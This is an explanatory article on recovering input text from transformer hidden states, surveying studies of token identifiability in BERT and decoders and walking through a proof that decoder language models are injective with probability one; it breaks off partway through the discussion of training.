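# Recovering input text from transformer hidden states, and whether language models are injective

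## What does it mean to recover a text from a model's hidden states?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks that turn a text into vectors (lists of numbers) and change those vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors inside the network are its hidden states. Recovering a text from hidden states, also called inverting them, means working out the original words from those vectors alone.

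Recovering text from hidden states matters in practice because some systems store or send hidden states instead of the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) gives the examples of a device that runs the first layers of a model and sends the result to a server, and a search system that stores the hidden states of sensitive documents. An eavesdropper who obtains these states learns nothing about the wording unless the states can be inverted, which would reveal the text.

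### From a sentence to its hidden states

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) follows the unfinished sentence "So long and thanks for" through a transformer. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The open model Mistral-7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In the textbook's sentence, each of the five words is one token.

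Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called an embedding, which the model learned in training. When "thanks" is the fourth token, the model adds a vector for the fourth position to its embedding. The sum is the input vector for that position, so the same token has different input vectors in different positions. Many newer models skip this addition and encode position later, inside attention.

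The input vectors then pass through the layers, of which a model may have 12, or 96, or more. Each layer has two working parts. Attention brings in material from other positions. For position i it computes a weighted sum,

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, over all j ≤ i,

where vⱼ is a vector computed from position j, and the weights αᵢⱼ are positive, add up to 1, and are larger where a comparison of the two positions gives a higher score. Several such sums run side by side in each layer. After attention comes a feedforward network, a small network that works on each position separately.

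Each part adds its result to the vector it receives, so the vector at each position is a running total of the original embedding and the output of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream.

A position's hidden state at a given layer is its running vector after that layer. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so the five tokens give five hidden states per layer and sixty in all. To predict the next token, the model uses the hidden state at "for" after the last layer to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. In the textbook's example, the next token is "all".

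The condition j ≤ i in the formula means that the model is a decoder, the type of transformer used in the GPT models. Each position in a decoder draws only on itself and the positions before it, so the hidden state at "thanks" is the same whether the next word is "for" or "to". In an encoder, such as Google's BERT (2018), all the tokens attend to each other, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, so the state at "thanks" also depends on "for". This difference matters for inversion because a decoder's first hidden state carries information about the first token only, the second about the first two, and so on. Only the state at the final position, called the last-token state, can depend on the whole prompt (the text that goes into the model).

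### Injective maps and collisions

A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. For prompts s and s′, with r(s) for the hidden state that the model computes at the last position, the condition is:

if s ≠ s′, then r(s) ≠ r(s′).

Two different prompts with the same hidden state form a collision. Exact recovery is impossible for that pair, since the hidden state could have come from either prompt. For example, mapping English words to their lengths produces many collisions, while mapping cars to their registration numbers within one country should produce none.

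At first sight a transformer ought to be full of collisions too, because several of its parts are many-to-one. Attention adds vectors up, and different vectors can have the same sum. Layer normalisation is the plainest case. It is a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range, and in most modern designs it comes just before attention and again just before the feedforward network. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) gives the formula, without the adjustable gain and shift that models usually add, as

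LN(x) = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean of the vector's entries and σ their standard deviation. The vector (1, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (−1, 1). The vector (2, 6) has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so it becomes (−1, 1) as well. In fact every pair of numbers whose second entry is the larger one lands on (−1, 1), and every pair whose first entry is the larger one lands on (1, −1). Almost the whole plane shrinks to two points. On the set of all vectors, then, layer normalisation is very far from injective.

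A language model's inputs, however, are prompts rather than arbitrary vectors, and a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts. Suppose a toy vocabulary has two tokens, "yes" with the embedding (1, 3) and "no" with the embedding (3, 1). Normalisation sends them to (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so they remain distinct. If "no" had the embedding (2, 6) instead, both tokens would be sent to (−1, 1). Whether two tokens collide therefore depends on their embeddings as well as the normalisation formula.

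The toy example also makes collisions look more likely than they are, because its vectors have only two entries. A third token would have to collide with "yes" or "no", since there are only two possible results. In general, a vector collides with x if it can be made by stretching x by a positive factor and adding the same number to every entry. These vectors form a half-plane, which is half of a two-dimensional space, but in 768 dimensions a vector picked at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of lying in that half-plane.

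In real implementations, programmers divide by √(σ² + ε) instead of σ, where ε is a small constant, because σ is zero when all the entries of a vector are equal and the division would fail. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes the constant's effect as sometimes non-negligible, and here it stops (1, 3) and (2, 6) from colliding. With ε = 0.00001, the first becomes (−0.999995, 0.999995) and the second becomes roughly (−0.999999, 0.999999), although the two results are equal again if rounded to four decimals. Rosario Freytes (2026) proves in *Architecture Before the Formula* that with the constant in place, and provided that no gain is zero, the only vectors that still merge are those that differ by the same number in every entry, such as (1, 3) and (2, 4).

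Two running vectors that look identical after normalisation can still differ at the end of the layer. Normalisation acts only on the copy that goes into attention or the feedforward network, and the layer adds the result to the unnormalised original. Suppose the running vectors are (1, 3) and (2, 4), and the result is the same vector b for both. Then (1, 3) + b still differs from (2, 4) + b. Rosario Freytes shows that inside a layer of this design, complete states can merge only at the two additions, where the results would have to cancel the difference between the originals exactly. The final normalisation, just before the model scores the next token, is an exception because no original bypasses it.

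So a model with many-to-one parts may or may not be injective. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoders are injective with probability one, under assumptions about their components, random starting weights and training.

### An answer exists, someone can find it, the model uses it

A model being injective does not imply that anyone with a hidden state can read off the prompt, or that the model uses every word in the prompt.

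Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt can produce a given hidden state, but it doesn't provide a method for finding that prompt. In principle, one could run the model on every possible prompt and look for a match. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² five-token prompts, and testing a billion per second would take around a million years.

A practical algorithm has to use fewer trials, and how many it needs depends on which hidden states the observer has. If the observer has the states at all five positions of a decoder, they can recover the tokens one at a time from left to right, in at most 5 × 32,000 = 160,000 trials. Nikolaou and colleagues base their recovery method on this. An observer with only the last-token state can't recover the tokens one at a time in this way. Nikolaou and colleagues hold that exact recovery is still possible in principle in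 that case, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

A model may not use all the information that an observer can recover from its hidden states. For example, two prompts that differ by one capital letter could have hidden states that differ only in a late decimal place. An observer with exact numbers and a copy of the model could tell them apart, but the remaining layers might produce almost the same prediction for both. Rosario Freytes makes the general point that a computation can preserve every difference between its inputs and still change which of those differences a limited later step can use.

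### What the observer holds and what they want

Published results on inversion can look contradictory because studies differ in what the observer starts with. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, took single hidden states from BERT and tried to match each to the token at its position. The candidates were only the tokens of the same input, 58 on average, so the task was closer to answering a multiple-choice question than to reading a text. Nikolaou and colleagues, like Słowikowski and Majewski, use one layer's hidden states at every position of a prompt and aim to recover every token in order.

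*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) uses only the last-token state and recovers roughly half the tokens of 16-token passages, along with much of the gist. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) starts from a sentence embedding, a single vector that represents a whole text and that search systems use to find texts with similar meanings.

| What the observer holds | Size, for a text of T tokens | What they usually seek | Example |
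|---|---|---|---|
| One position's state | 1 vector | The token at that position | Brunner and colleagues |
| The full set of states from one layer | T vectors | The exact text | Nikolaou and colleagues; Słowikowski and Majewski |
| The last-token state alone | 1 vector | As many tokens as possible, and the gist | Zhao and colleagues |
| One sentence embedding | 1 vector | The exact text, or a close paraphrase | Morris and colleagues |

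The full set of hidden states grows with the text, so a longer prompt provides more evidence about its tokens. But a last-token state or a sentence embedding has the same number of entries whether the text has five tokens or five hundred.

Researchers also score recovery attempts in different ways. For example, the true text might be "So long and thanks for" and the attempt might read "So long and thanks to".

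- Exact match is the share of texts recovered with every token right and in order. This attempt counts as a failure.
- Token-level F1 ignores order and balances the share of recovered tokens that are correct against the share of true tokens that turned up. Both are four fifths here, so F1 is 0.8.
- BLEU, a measure from machine translation, compares runs of one to four consecutive tokens. Here it comes to about 0.67.

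The measures can differ widely on the same reconstructions. At one setting, the method of Morris and colleagues reached a token F1 of 96 and a BLEU of 83.9, both out of 100, on 32-token passages, but it recovered only 40.2% of the passages exactly. An approximate reconstruction could be enough to learn what a medical note is about, while recovering a password requires an exact match.

The observer's access to the model also matters. White-box access means having the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Słowikowski and Majewski assume this access, and the only information about the text their method needs, besides the hidden states, is its length, which anyone can get by counting the vectors. Anyone can get white-box access to a model with public weights, such as GPT-2 or BERT, by downloading it.

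Black-box access means being able to observe only the model's vectors or outputs. Morris and colleagues assume an attacker who never gets the weights but can submit any text to the embedding model and compare the resulting vector with the one to be inverted. The attacker can therefore check a guess and measure whether the next one is closer.

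## Can a token still be identified from its own hidden state in deep layers?

The obvious token to look for in a single hidden state is the one at that position. After one layer this should be fairly easy, because the token's own embedding is still a large part of the vector. After twelve layers, attention has added information from the rest of the text twelve times. Researchers have often assumed that the vector at "thanks" still represents "thanks" at that depth, for example when they draw attention weights as lines between words. Brunner and colleagues found this assumption in more than a dozen earlier papers and tested it on BERT.

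### Matching BERT's hidden states to their tokens

The experiment used the base version of BERT, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The input was 408 examples from a Microsoft collection of paraphrases, each a pair of usually similarly worded sentences. The examples contained 21,723 tokens in total, each with one input vector and 12 hidden states.

Identifying a token takes two steps. A map g turns the hidden state into an estimate of the input vector at the same position. A lookup then compares this estimate with the input vectors of all the tokens in the same example and picks the nearest. With eᵢ for the hidden state at position i and xᵢ for the input vector there, the token counts as identified if

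NN(g(eᵢ)) = xᵢ,

where NN stands for the nearest candidate. The identifiability rate is the percentage of tokens for which this holds. Random guessing would score about 1.7%, since an example has 58 tokens on average.

The right map isn't known in advance, so Brunner and colleagues trained one for each layer. They trained on 70% of the data, used 15% to decide when to stop, and tested on the remaining 15%, keeping all tokens from a sentence in the same split. The simplest map was linear, which means it only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix. They also tried a small neural network. They measured nearness by both ordinary distance and cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their lengths.

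Looking up the raw hidden state directly identifies tokens well up to about layer 4, after which accuracy declines steadily. With a linear map and cosine distance, the identification rate at layer 12 is still 93%. The deep hidden states therefore still contain most of the identity information that the raw lookup misses, and a linear map can recover it. Because cosine distance worked better than Euclidean distance, Brunner and colleagues suspect that a token's identity lies mainly in the direction of its hidden state.

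They also applied each layer's map to the hidden states of the other layers. The accuracy of a map trained at layer 1 drops quickly in later layers, to below 70% at layers 11 and 12. A map trained at layer 12 is 94% accurate there and more accurate on almost every earlier layer. A plausible reason is that the layer-12 map has to rely on directions that still encode the token's identity after the final layer, and those directions also encoded it in earlier layers, while the layer-1 map can rely on directions that later layers overwrite.

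Even a map trained at layer 11 does suddenly worse on layer 12, the last layer. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to one of BERT's two training tasks, judging whether one sentence follows another. That task uses only the final hidden state of a special token at the start of the input, so the final states of the ordinary tokens could change without affecting it.

### Could position give the answer away?

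The 93% comes from a fairly easy test, because the lookup chose among the tokens in a pair of sentences rather than BERT's full vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. If the pair contains only one word for an animal, an estimate just accurate enough to indicate an animal may well be nearest to the right candidate.

The test is also easier because the input vectors include a vector for the position and, in BERT, another for the segment, meaning the first or second sentence of the pair. Since no two candidates share a position, a hidden state that encoded its exact position but nothing about the word could, in principle, still be matched to the right candidate.

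Brunner and colleagues reply by citing Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), who found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. Tokens remain identifiable in much later layers, so they argue that BERT can't be relying on position alone. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because some positional information could remain in those layers. Even a rough position would narrow 58 candidates to a handful, and a rough idea of the word could then be enough to identify the token.

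The final hidden states probably keep some information about where a token was in the input. In the paper's one printed example, a randomly picked pair of sentences about a pie business, 31 of the 42 tokens occur more than once. Under the definition above, picking the wrong copy of the right word is a mistake, because the two copies have different input vectors. A lookup that got every word right but had to guess between copies would average 26 out of 42, or 62%. If the other examples are similar, reaching 93% would require some information about position or segment.

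Someone who knew each word in the pie example, and which of the two sentences (segments) it came from, would correctly identify 41 of the 42 tokens on average. So BERT may well lose exact positions and still allow a score of 93%, as long as the word and the segment survive. Brunner and colleagues didn't test the effects of word, segment and position separately. They got similar results on two other collections, one of which consists of short sentences averaging 11 tokens, but the candidates there also came from the same input. The experiment shows that a deep hidden state is enough to tell a token from the others in its input, but it leaves open how much the word itself contributes.

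### A tenth of the state can be enough

Brunner and colleagues also measured how much of each hidden state comes from its own token. They did this with gradients, which describe how far an output moves when an input changes very slightly. For the hidden state eⱼ at position j, the share of the token at position i is

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖.

The numerator measures how sensitive eⱼ is to small changes in the input vector xᵢ, and the denominator sums this sensitivity over every token in the input, so the shares sum to 1. The median share of a token in its own hidden state is 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

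A lookup can identify 93% of tokens from their vectors, even though those vectors depend heavily on other tokens. This is partly because a token usually remains the largest single contributor to its own state. Its 10.7% share is large for an input of 58 tokens, where an equal split would give each token 1.7%.

In the last two layers, however, another token influences the hidden state most in 30% of cases. The lookup fails on only 7% of tokens at layer 12, so at least 23% of tokens are identifiable despite another token's greater influence.

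The rest of the answer is that a small contribution can be easy to separate from a large one. Suppose a hidden state has just two entries,

(0.1a, 0.9b),

where a is +1 or −1 depending on the token, and b depends on the context. A small change in b moves the state nine times as far as an equal change in a, so the token's share is 10%. Yet multiplying the first entry by 10 gives a exactly, whatever b is. If the state were the single number 0.1a + 0.9b instead, an observer who didn't know b could not in general work out a. The shares are 10% and 90% in both cases, so shares alone can't show whether the token is recoverable. What matters is whether the token and the context push the state in different directions, and a vector with 768 entries has a lot of room for that.

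The example also shows that a small share makes recovery more sensitive to error. An error of 0.2 in the first entry can turn +1 into −1, while the same error in the second entry would change the estimate of b by only about 0.22.

By the last layer, nouns, verbs and adjectives account for a larger share of their own hidden states than prepositions, pronouns and words like "the" do. Brunner and colleagues found that, despite the mixing, nearby tokens are much harder to recover from a hidden state than the token at the same position. They trained maps to recover tokens one, two or three places away, and the results got worse with both distance and depth.

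### Choosing from the whole vocabulary

Klafka and Ettinger (2020) ran a cleaner test of word identity in *Spying on your neighbors*. All their sentences had the same five-word form, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained probes, small models that predict a property from hidden states, to identify which of 30 nouns was the subject. Each probe was given states from only one position, so it could not use position to identify the noun.

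The probes were far more accurate on the noun's own state in BERT's final layer than the 3.3% expected by chance, but still well below 100%. General features were often much easier to detect, and probes could tell a singular subject from a plural one almost perfectly.

In the first GPT model, a decoder, a classifier identified the subject noun more accurately from the state at the second "the" than from the noun's own state. Klafka and Ettinger concluded that these models encode general features of words more strongly than the exact words, though they acknowledged that a stronger classifier might do better.

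A stronger classifier did better, at least for BERT. Scholars who study modern novels often can't publish the texts they work on because of copyright, and one proposal was to publish BERT's hidden states instead, on the assumption that nobody could reconstruct the novel from them. To test this, Kugler, Münker and colleagues (2021), in *InvBERT*, trained a classifier that takes one hidden state at a time and predicts which of the 30,522 tokens produced it. The classifier gets no list of candidates from the sentence, and its target is the token itself, without position information.

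A sentence counted as a failure if even one token was wrong. The table gives the figures for classifiers trained on action fan fiction, each tested on unseen text from the same genre and on older books from Project Gutenberg.

| Lines of training text | Perfect sentences, same genre | Perfect sentences, Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| 5,903,010 | 99.3% | 86.9% |
| 590,818 | 97.7% | 78.4% |
| 59,330 | 79.0% | 44.3% |
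| 5,864 | 21.8% | 9.5% |

For BERT, the top row largely settles the doubts about Brunner and colleagues' test. A classifier can pick the word itself out of the full vocabulary nearly every time. If errors were independent, recovering every token in a 15-token sentence 99.3% of the time would require getting each token right about 99.95% of the time.

Within each column of the table, the hidden states are the same in every row, and only the classifier's training changes. A low score can therefore mean that the classifier had too few training examples, rather than that the hidden state no longer identifies the token. This probably explains much of the gap between BERT's results in *Spying on your neighbors* and those in *InvBERT*. It also casts doubt on a remark by Brunner and colleagues, who saw the scores of their small neural network level off at 82% in layer 11 and concluded that more data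 would add little. They had about 20,000 tokens, whereas Kugler and colleagues had millions of lines.

Classifiers trained on less data tend to mistake a word for one close in meaning. In sample quotations from the Harry Potter books, the classifier trained on 1% of the training data predicted "subordinates" instead of "inferiors", and the one trained on 0.1% predicted "dinner" instead of "pudding". Words with similar uses seem to have similar hidden states, so a classifier needs more examples to tell them apart.

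All these classifiers had access to BERT's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Without it, an observer doesn't know which pieces of text the vectors stand for. For that case, Kugler and colleagues had to train their own tokenizer and a larger model that wrote out each sentence from all its hidden states together. On the action stories, this approach still recovered 91.7% of sentences perfectly with the full training data, but only 2.5% with the smallest training set.

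### In decoders, the clusters spread with depth

BERT might be a favourable case for identifying tokens, because its training included filling in masked words, which encourages distinct states for different tokens. A decoder learns to predict the next token, so its final state at "thanks" needs to carry information about what comes next.

Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) studied three decoders (Llama-3.2, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2) and BERT in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*. In their setting, volunteers' computers each run a few layers of a large model and pass the hidden states on, so any participant could try to read other people's prompts.

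Their method grew out of a simple comparison. They ran "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" through GPT-2 and Llama-3.2, then changed "dog" to "cat". After one layer, the hidden states at the changed word differed a great deal. At the later words, which could in principle have changed just as much, the differences were small. They summed this up as

eᵢ = g(tᵢ) + ε(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where tᵢ is the token at position i, g(tᵢ) is a large part that depends on the token, and ε is a smaller shift that depends on what came before it. If this is right, then all the hidden states for "which", from thousands of different sentences, should form one cluster, and those for "the" another. Plots of Llama-3.2's states after layers 6 and 16 show such clusters for common words.

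Identifying a token then means deciding which cluster its hidden state belongs to. Luo and colleagues trained a six-layer neural network to do this over the whole vocabulary. When the training text resembled the target prompts, the network identified more than 90% of tokens at every layer they tested, including the last, in all four models.

Accuracy was lower when the training and test texts came from different sources. At layer 32 of GPT-2, a classifier trained on Wikipedia identified 98% of tokens in other Wikipedia text but only 61% in a set of questions. This was mainly because about a quarter of the tokens in the questions never occurred in the training text, so the classifier had no examples of their clusters to learn from. Luo and colleagues fixed this by putting each missing token after each of 256 random strings of other tokens and adding the resulting hidden states to the training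 data.

The table compares this attack with one that had much less data, only one or sixteen examples of each token in the vocabulary. The second attack finds the nearest known state, trains a classifier on the confident matches, and uses a language model to fill the remaining gaps. The two attacks used different test prompts, so the trend along each row is more reliable than the exact differences between rows.

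| Model | Examples available | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Wikipedia text plus made-up examples | 97% | 84% | 81% |
| Phi-3.5 | 16 per token | 100% | 60% | 31% |
| Phi-3.5 | 1 per token | 92% | 40% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2 | Wikipedia text plus made-up examples | 92% | 89% | 81% |
| Llama-3.2 | 16 per token | 95% | 70% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 per token | 87% | 51% | 13% |

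Accuracy falls with depth in every row, but it falls much further in the rows with few examples. In the early layers the clusters are compact and far apart, so one example is enough to locate each one fairly well. Deeper in the model they spread out and overlap, at least in the few dimensions a plot can show, and finding the boundaries takes many examples. With one example per token, the accuracy of a plain nearest-neighbour search on GPT-2 dropped from 77% in an early layer to 11% in a late one. BERT's clusters spread less than the decoders' clusters, which Luo and colleagues attribute to BERT's training to predict masked words.

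These classifiers treat the effect of context as noise that spreads out each token's cluster. Someone who has already recovered the earlier tokens can account for that effect exactly. Nikolaou and colleagues recover whole prompts this way.

### Where a token's identity fades

An average of 90% can hide much lower accuracy for some kinds of token. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found one such kind in two larger decoders, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state. For most tokens, the probes showed no unusual loss of accuracy. But at the last token of a word or name that spans several tokens, accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it.

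For example, Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these means much by itself, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the last piece with a representation of the whole word. They saw the same pattern with names such as "Star Wars", and it didn't seem to come from an imbalance in the probes' training data.

Other experiments support this explanation. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) examines words that normally have their own token but are artificially split into pieces, such as "cats" split so that it ends in "ts". In Llama-2-7B, the hidden state at the last piece comes to resemble the state for the whole word. The effect grows after the fourth layer, peaks around layers 16 and 17, and then weakens. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports a similar effect when words are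 fed in one character at a time. In all the models tested, the hidden states of the characters come to encode many of the usual whole-word tokens.

So a probe trained to detect "astern" may fail because the state now represents "northeastern". An observer who can read "northeastern" from the state and has the tokenizer can still work out that its last piece was "astern". A linear probe's failure also doesn't show that the token's information is gone, only that the probe didn't learn a linear map that recovers it. Luo and colleagues' non-linear classifiers scored highly on Llama-3.2, which suggests that the information usually survives, although that is a different Llama model and their figures average over all tokens.

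Tokens can also be hard to identify because they resemble each other. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, compared pairs such as "their" and "there", "1847" and "1851", and "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen". They put both tokens in the same template sentences and measured the distance between their hidden states at each layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model. Every pair's distance stayed close to zero through most of the model and grew only in the last few layers. Pairs of numbers remained close even at the end.

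Jaiswal and colleagues at Apple call this contextual collapse and write that a distinction is permanently lost once the middle layers erase it. For these pairs, though, the middle layers can't have erased it completely. The model is a decoder and everything before the swapped word is identical, so if the two states at that position had been equal at some layer, they would have stayed equal in every later layer. The distances in the last layers are small but not zero, so none of these pairs is a collision.

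It is also hard to say how small these distances are, because Jaiswal and colleagues report raw values, and a distance of 1 means something different between vectors of length 2 and vectors of length 200. For a classifier like Luo and colleagues', it would be useful to compare the distances with how far the state for "ibuprofen" moves from one sentence to another. If it moves further than the distance between "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", the two clusters may overlap, and a classifier that ignores the context could confuse the drugs. An observer who knows the context could still compare the two candidates directly.

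The closeness of hidden states may be a bigger problem for the model than for an observer. A feedforward network can magnify distances by at most some factor L, so two hidden states δ apart produce outputs at most Lδ apart. If the ideal outputs are C apart, at least one output must be off by (C − Lδ)/2 or more. With δ = 0.01, L = 10 and C = 1, the outputs are at most 0.1 apart, and the larger error is at least 0.45. Training could raise L, but the network would then magnify every other small difference in its input too, whereas an observer can magnify one difference a million times without affecting anything else.

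As a remedy, Jaiswal and colleagues give every layer a fresh copy of the token's identity, from extra tables with an entry for each token. At a billion parameters, their largest version raised the average score on eight standard benchmarks from 61.4 to 63.7. This gain fits the idea that the ordinary model has trouble using distinctions that are still present in its hidden states, but it isn't strong evidence, because the tables also add many parameters, which might have helped anyway.

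## Why would a decoder give different prompts different hidden states?

In Jaiswal and colleagues' experiment, "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" had very similar hidden states but never identical ones. A proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, released in October 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026, suggests that this is normal for a decoder. It shows that different prompts have different last-token states with probability one, in exact arithmetic and under assumptions about the model and its training.

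The result is less obvious for the last-token state than for the full set of states. If "dog" changes to "cat" early in a long prompt, the change first appears in the vector at that position. It reaches the final position only through attention, and other changes could cancel it on the way. An earlier proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025), for models with random weights, covered only the full set of states.

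### The theorem and its assumptions

Let θ stand for all the model's weights, written as one long list of numbers, and r(s; θ) for the last-token state of prompt s after the final layer. The theorem assumes:

- a decoder whose hidden states have at least four entries, with at least one attention head (one of the weighted sums that run side by side) per layer and a learned vector for each position, which the model adds to the token's embedding
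- a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length
- components that are all real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness
- random starting weights from a distribution with a density, such as a normal or uniform distribution
- finitely many steps of gradient descent on the usual next-token loss, each with a step size between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one, the weights θ_T after T training steps satisfy

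if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all pairs of prompts at once. The same holds for the states after any earlier layer, because the first few layers of a decoder are themselves a smaller decoder.

The probability is over the starting weights, not over prompts. Once the weights are fixed, a model either has a collision or doesn't. A distribution with a density gives probability zero to any set of measure zero (one with no volume, such as a line in a plane). So the proof has to show that the weights that cause collisions form such a set, and that training doesn't move the weights into it.

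### A model with two tokens

Suppose a model has only the tokens a and b, with embeddings e_a and e_b, and its last-token state is the sum of the embeddings in the prompt. The prompts "ab" and "ba" then collide for every choice of weights, because e_a + e_b and e_b + e_a are the same vector.

Now let the model multiply the first embedding by a number p₁ and the second by p₂. The difference between the two states becomes

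(p₁e_a + p₂e_b) − (p₁e_b + p₂e_a) = (p₁ − p₂)(e_a − e_b).

This is zero only if p₁ = p₂ or e_a = e_b. If the weights come from a continuous distribution, each equality has probability zero.

The plain sum always gives "ab" and "ba" the same value, while the version with position weights almost never does. A collision can't occur for an intermediate share of weights, such as a third. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the same is true of transformers, so if one choice of weights gives two prompts different hidden states, almost every choice does.

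Without information about position, a real decoder would, like the plain sum, give some different prompts the same hidden state. For example, if "no" and "no no" are split into one token per word, every position in both prompts starts with the same vector. Attention takes a weighted average of identical vectors, which equals that vector whatever the weights are. The last-token states of the two prompts are therefore equal after every layer.

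Adding a different vector at each position prevents this. Many newer models encode position only inside attention, which doesn't separate this pair because it changes only the weights of the average. The theorem's assumption about position vectors therefore matters. A special start token before both prompts can also separate them, because attention then mixes in a different vector.

### Collisions for all weights or almost none

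For a given pair of prompts, the proof looks at the squared distance between their states,

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The two prompts collide at exactly those weights where h is zero. In the two-token model, h is (p₁ − p₂)²‖e_a − e_b‖².

For functions in general, the zeros could fill half the space. Suppose a model has a single weight w, its two tokens have input values 1 and 2, and it computes the state with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The states are ReLU(w) and ReLU(2w). They differ whenever w is positive, but both are zero whenever w is negative, so half of all weights cause a collision.

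A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series, which is like a polynomial with possibly infinitely many terms. The values of such a function on a small region determine it everywhere, so if it is zero on a small region, it is zero everywhere. By a stronger standard theorem, a real-analytic function of the weights is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero.

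GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Its formula is

GELU(x) = xΦ(x),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU is real-analytic, although it isn't injective, since it dips below zero for negative inputs and then climbs back towards zero. With GELU in the one-weight model, the two states are equal only at w = 0 and at about w = −0.51. Two points on a line have no length, so a random w avoids them with probability one.

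To use this theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues check whether each part of a decoder is real-analytic. Matrix multiplication and vector addition are polynomial. Attention weights are exponentials divided by a positive sum. Layer normalisation divides by √(σ² + ε), which can't be zero because ε is positive. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are real-analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero.

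Programmers usually stop a decoder from looking ahead by setting the attention scores of later positions to minus infinity, which isn't a real number. To avoid this, Nikolaou and colleagues multiply the exponentials of those scores by zero, which gives the same attention weights.

The proof requires the activation function, the non-linear function inside the feedforward network, to be real-analytic. ReLU isn't, but all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues list, including versions of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, use activation functions that are. A decoder with ReLU might still be injective, but this proof wouldn't show it.

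### One choice of weights that separates two prompts

The next step is to show that, for each pair of prompts, h is nonzero for at least one choice of weights. The model with those weights doesn't have to be good at language.

It is easy to find weights that give two prompts different last-token states if the prompts end in different tokens or have different lengths. When all the weights inside the layers are zero, each layer adds nothing, so the last-token state is just the last token's embedding plus the vector for its position. If the position vectors are also zero, prompts with different last tokens get different states as long as those tokens have different embeddings. If all the embeddings are zero instead, prompts of different lengths get different states as long as their final positions have different vectors.

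"The dog slept" and "the cat slept" are harder because they have the same length and last token. For such pairs, Nikolaou and colleagues use one attention head in the first layer and set the rest of the network to zero. They choose the head's weights so that the final position attends almost entirely to position 2, where the prompts first differ. Apart from a scale factor, the head's value at position 2 is 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat".

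The other positions together get at most δ of the attention. If we ignore the scale factors from layer normalisation, the head's outputs for the two prompts differ by at least 1 − 3δ, which is 0.97 when δ = 0.01. The remaining layers pass this difference on unchanged.

The hidden states need at least four entries because of this construction. It uses three mutually perpendicular vectors to mark the chosen tokens, position 2 and the final position respectively. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, so all three must also be perpendicular to the vector (1, 1, …, 1), and four mutually perpendicular vectors need four dimensions.

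As printed, the construction fails for some pairs of prompts, but swapping the two prompts fixes this. The construction gives the same embedding to the last token and to the first prompt's token at the position where the two prompts differ. If the first prompt is "no yes" and the other is "yes yes", then "no" and "yes" get the same embedding, and the construction doesn't separate the prompts. If "yes yes" comes first instead, only "yes" gets that embedding, so the prompts separate. One of the two orders always works because the two differing tokens can't both equal the last token.

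Each pair of prompts therefore has its own measure-zero set of bad weights. The number of pairs is enormous but finite, and finitely many sets of measure zero still have measure zero when combined. In the two-token model, for example, the prompts "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" form six pairs. As long as e_a and e_b differ, collisions among them occur only on four lines in the plane of p₁ and p₂:

p₁ = 0, p₂ = 0, p₁ = p₂ and p₁ = −p₂.

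Four lines have no more area than one.

### Why training doesn't create a collision

The argument so far covers a model with random weights. Training moves the weights towards values that predict text well, and those values could in principle lie in the thin set where different prompts get the same hidden state.

The two-token model shows how this could happen. Suppose its training loss is ½(p₁ − p₂)², which penalises any difference between the position weights. A gradient step with step size η changes the difference to

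p₁′ − p₂′ = (1 − 2η)(p₁ − p₂).

With η = 0.5, a single step makes the two weights equal from any starting point, so "ab" and "ba" collide. With η = 0.1, each step shrinks the difference by a fifth. After 100 steps it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size, but it isn't zero.

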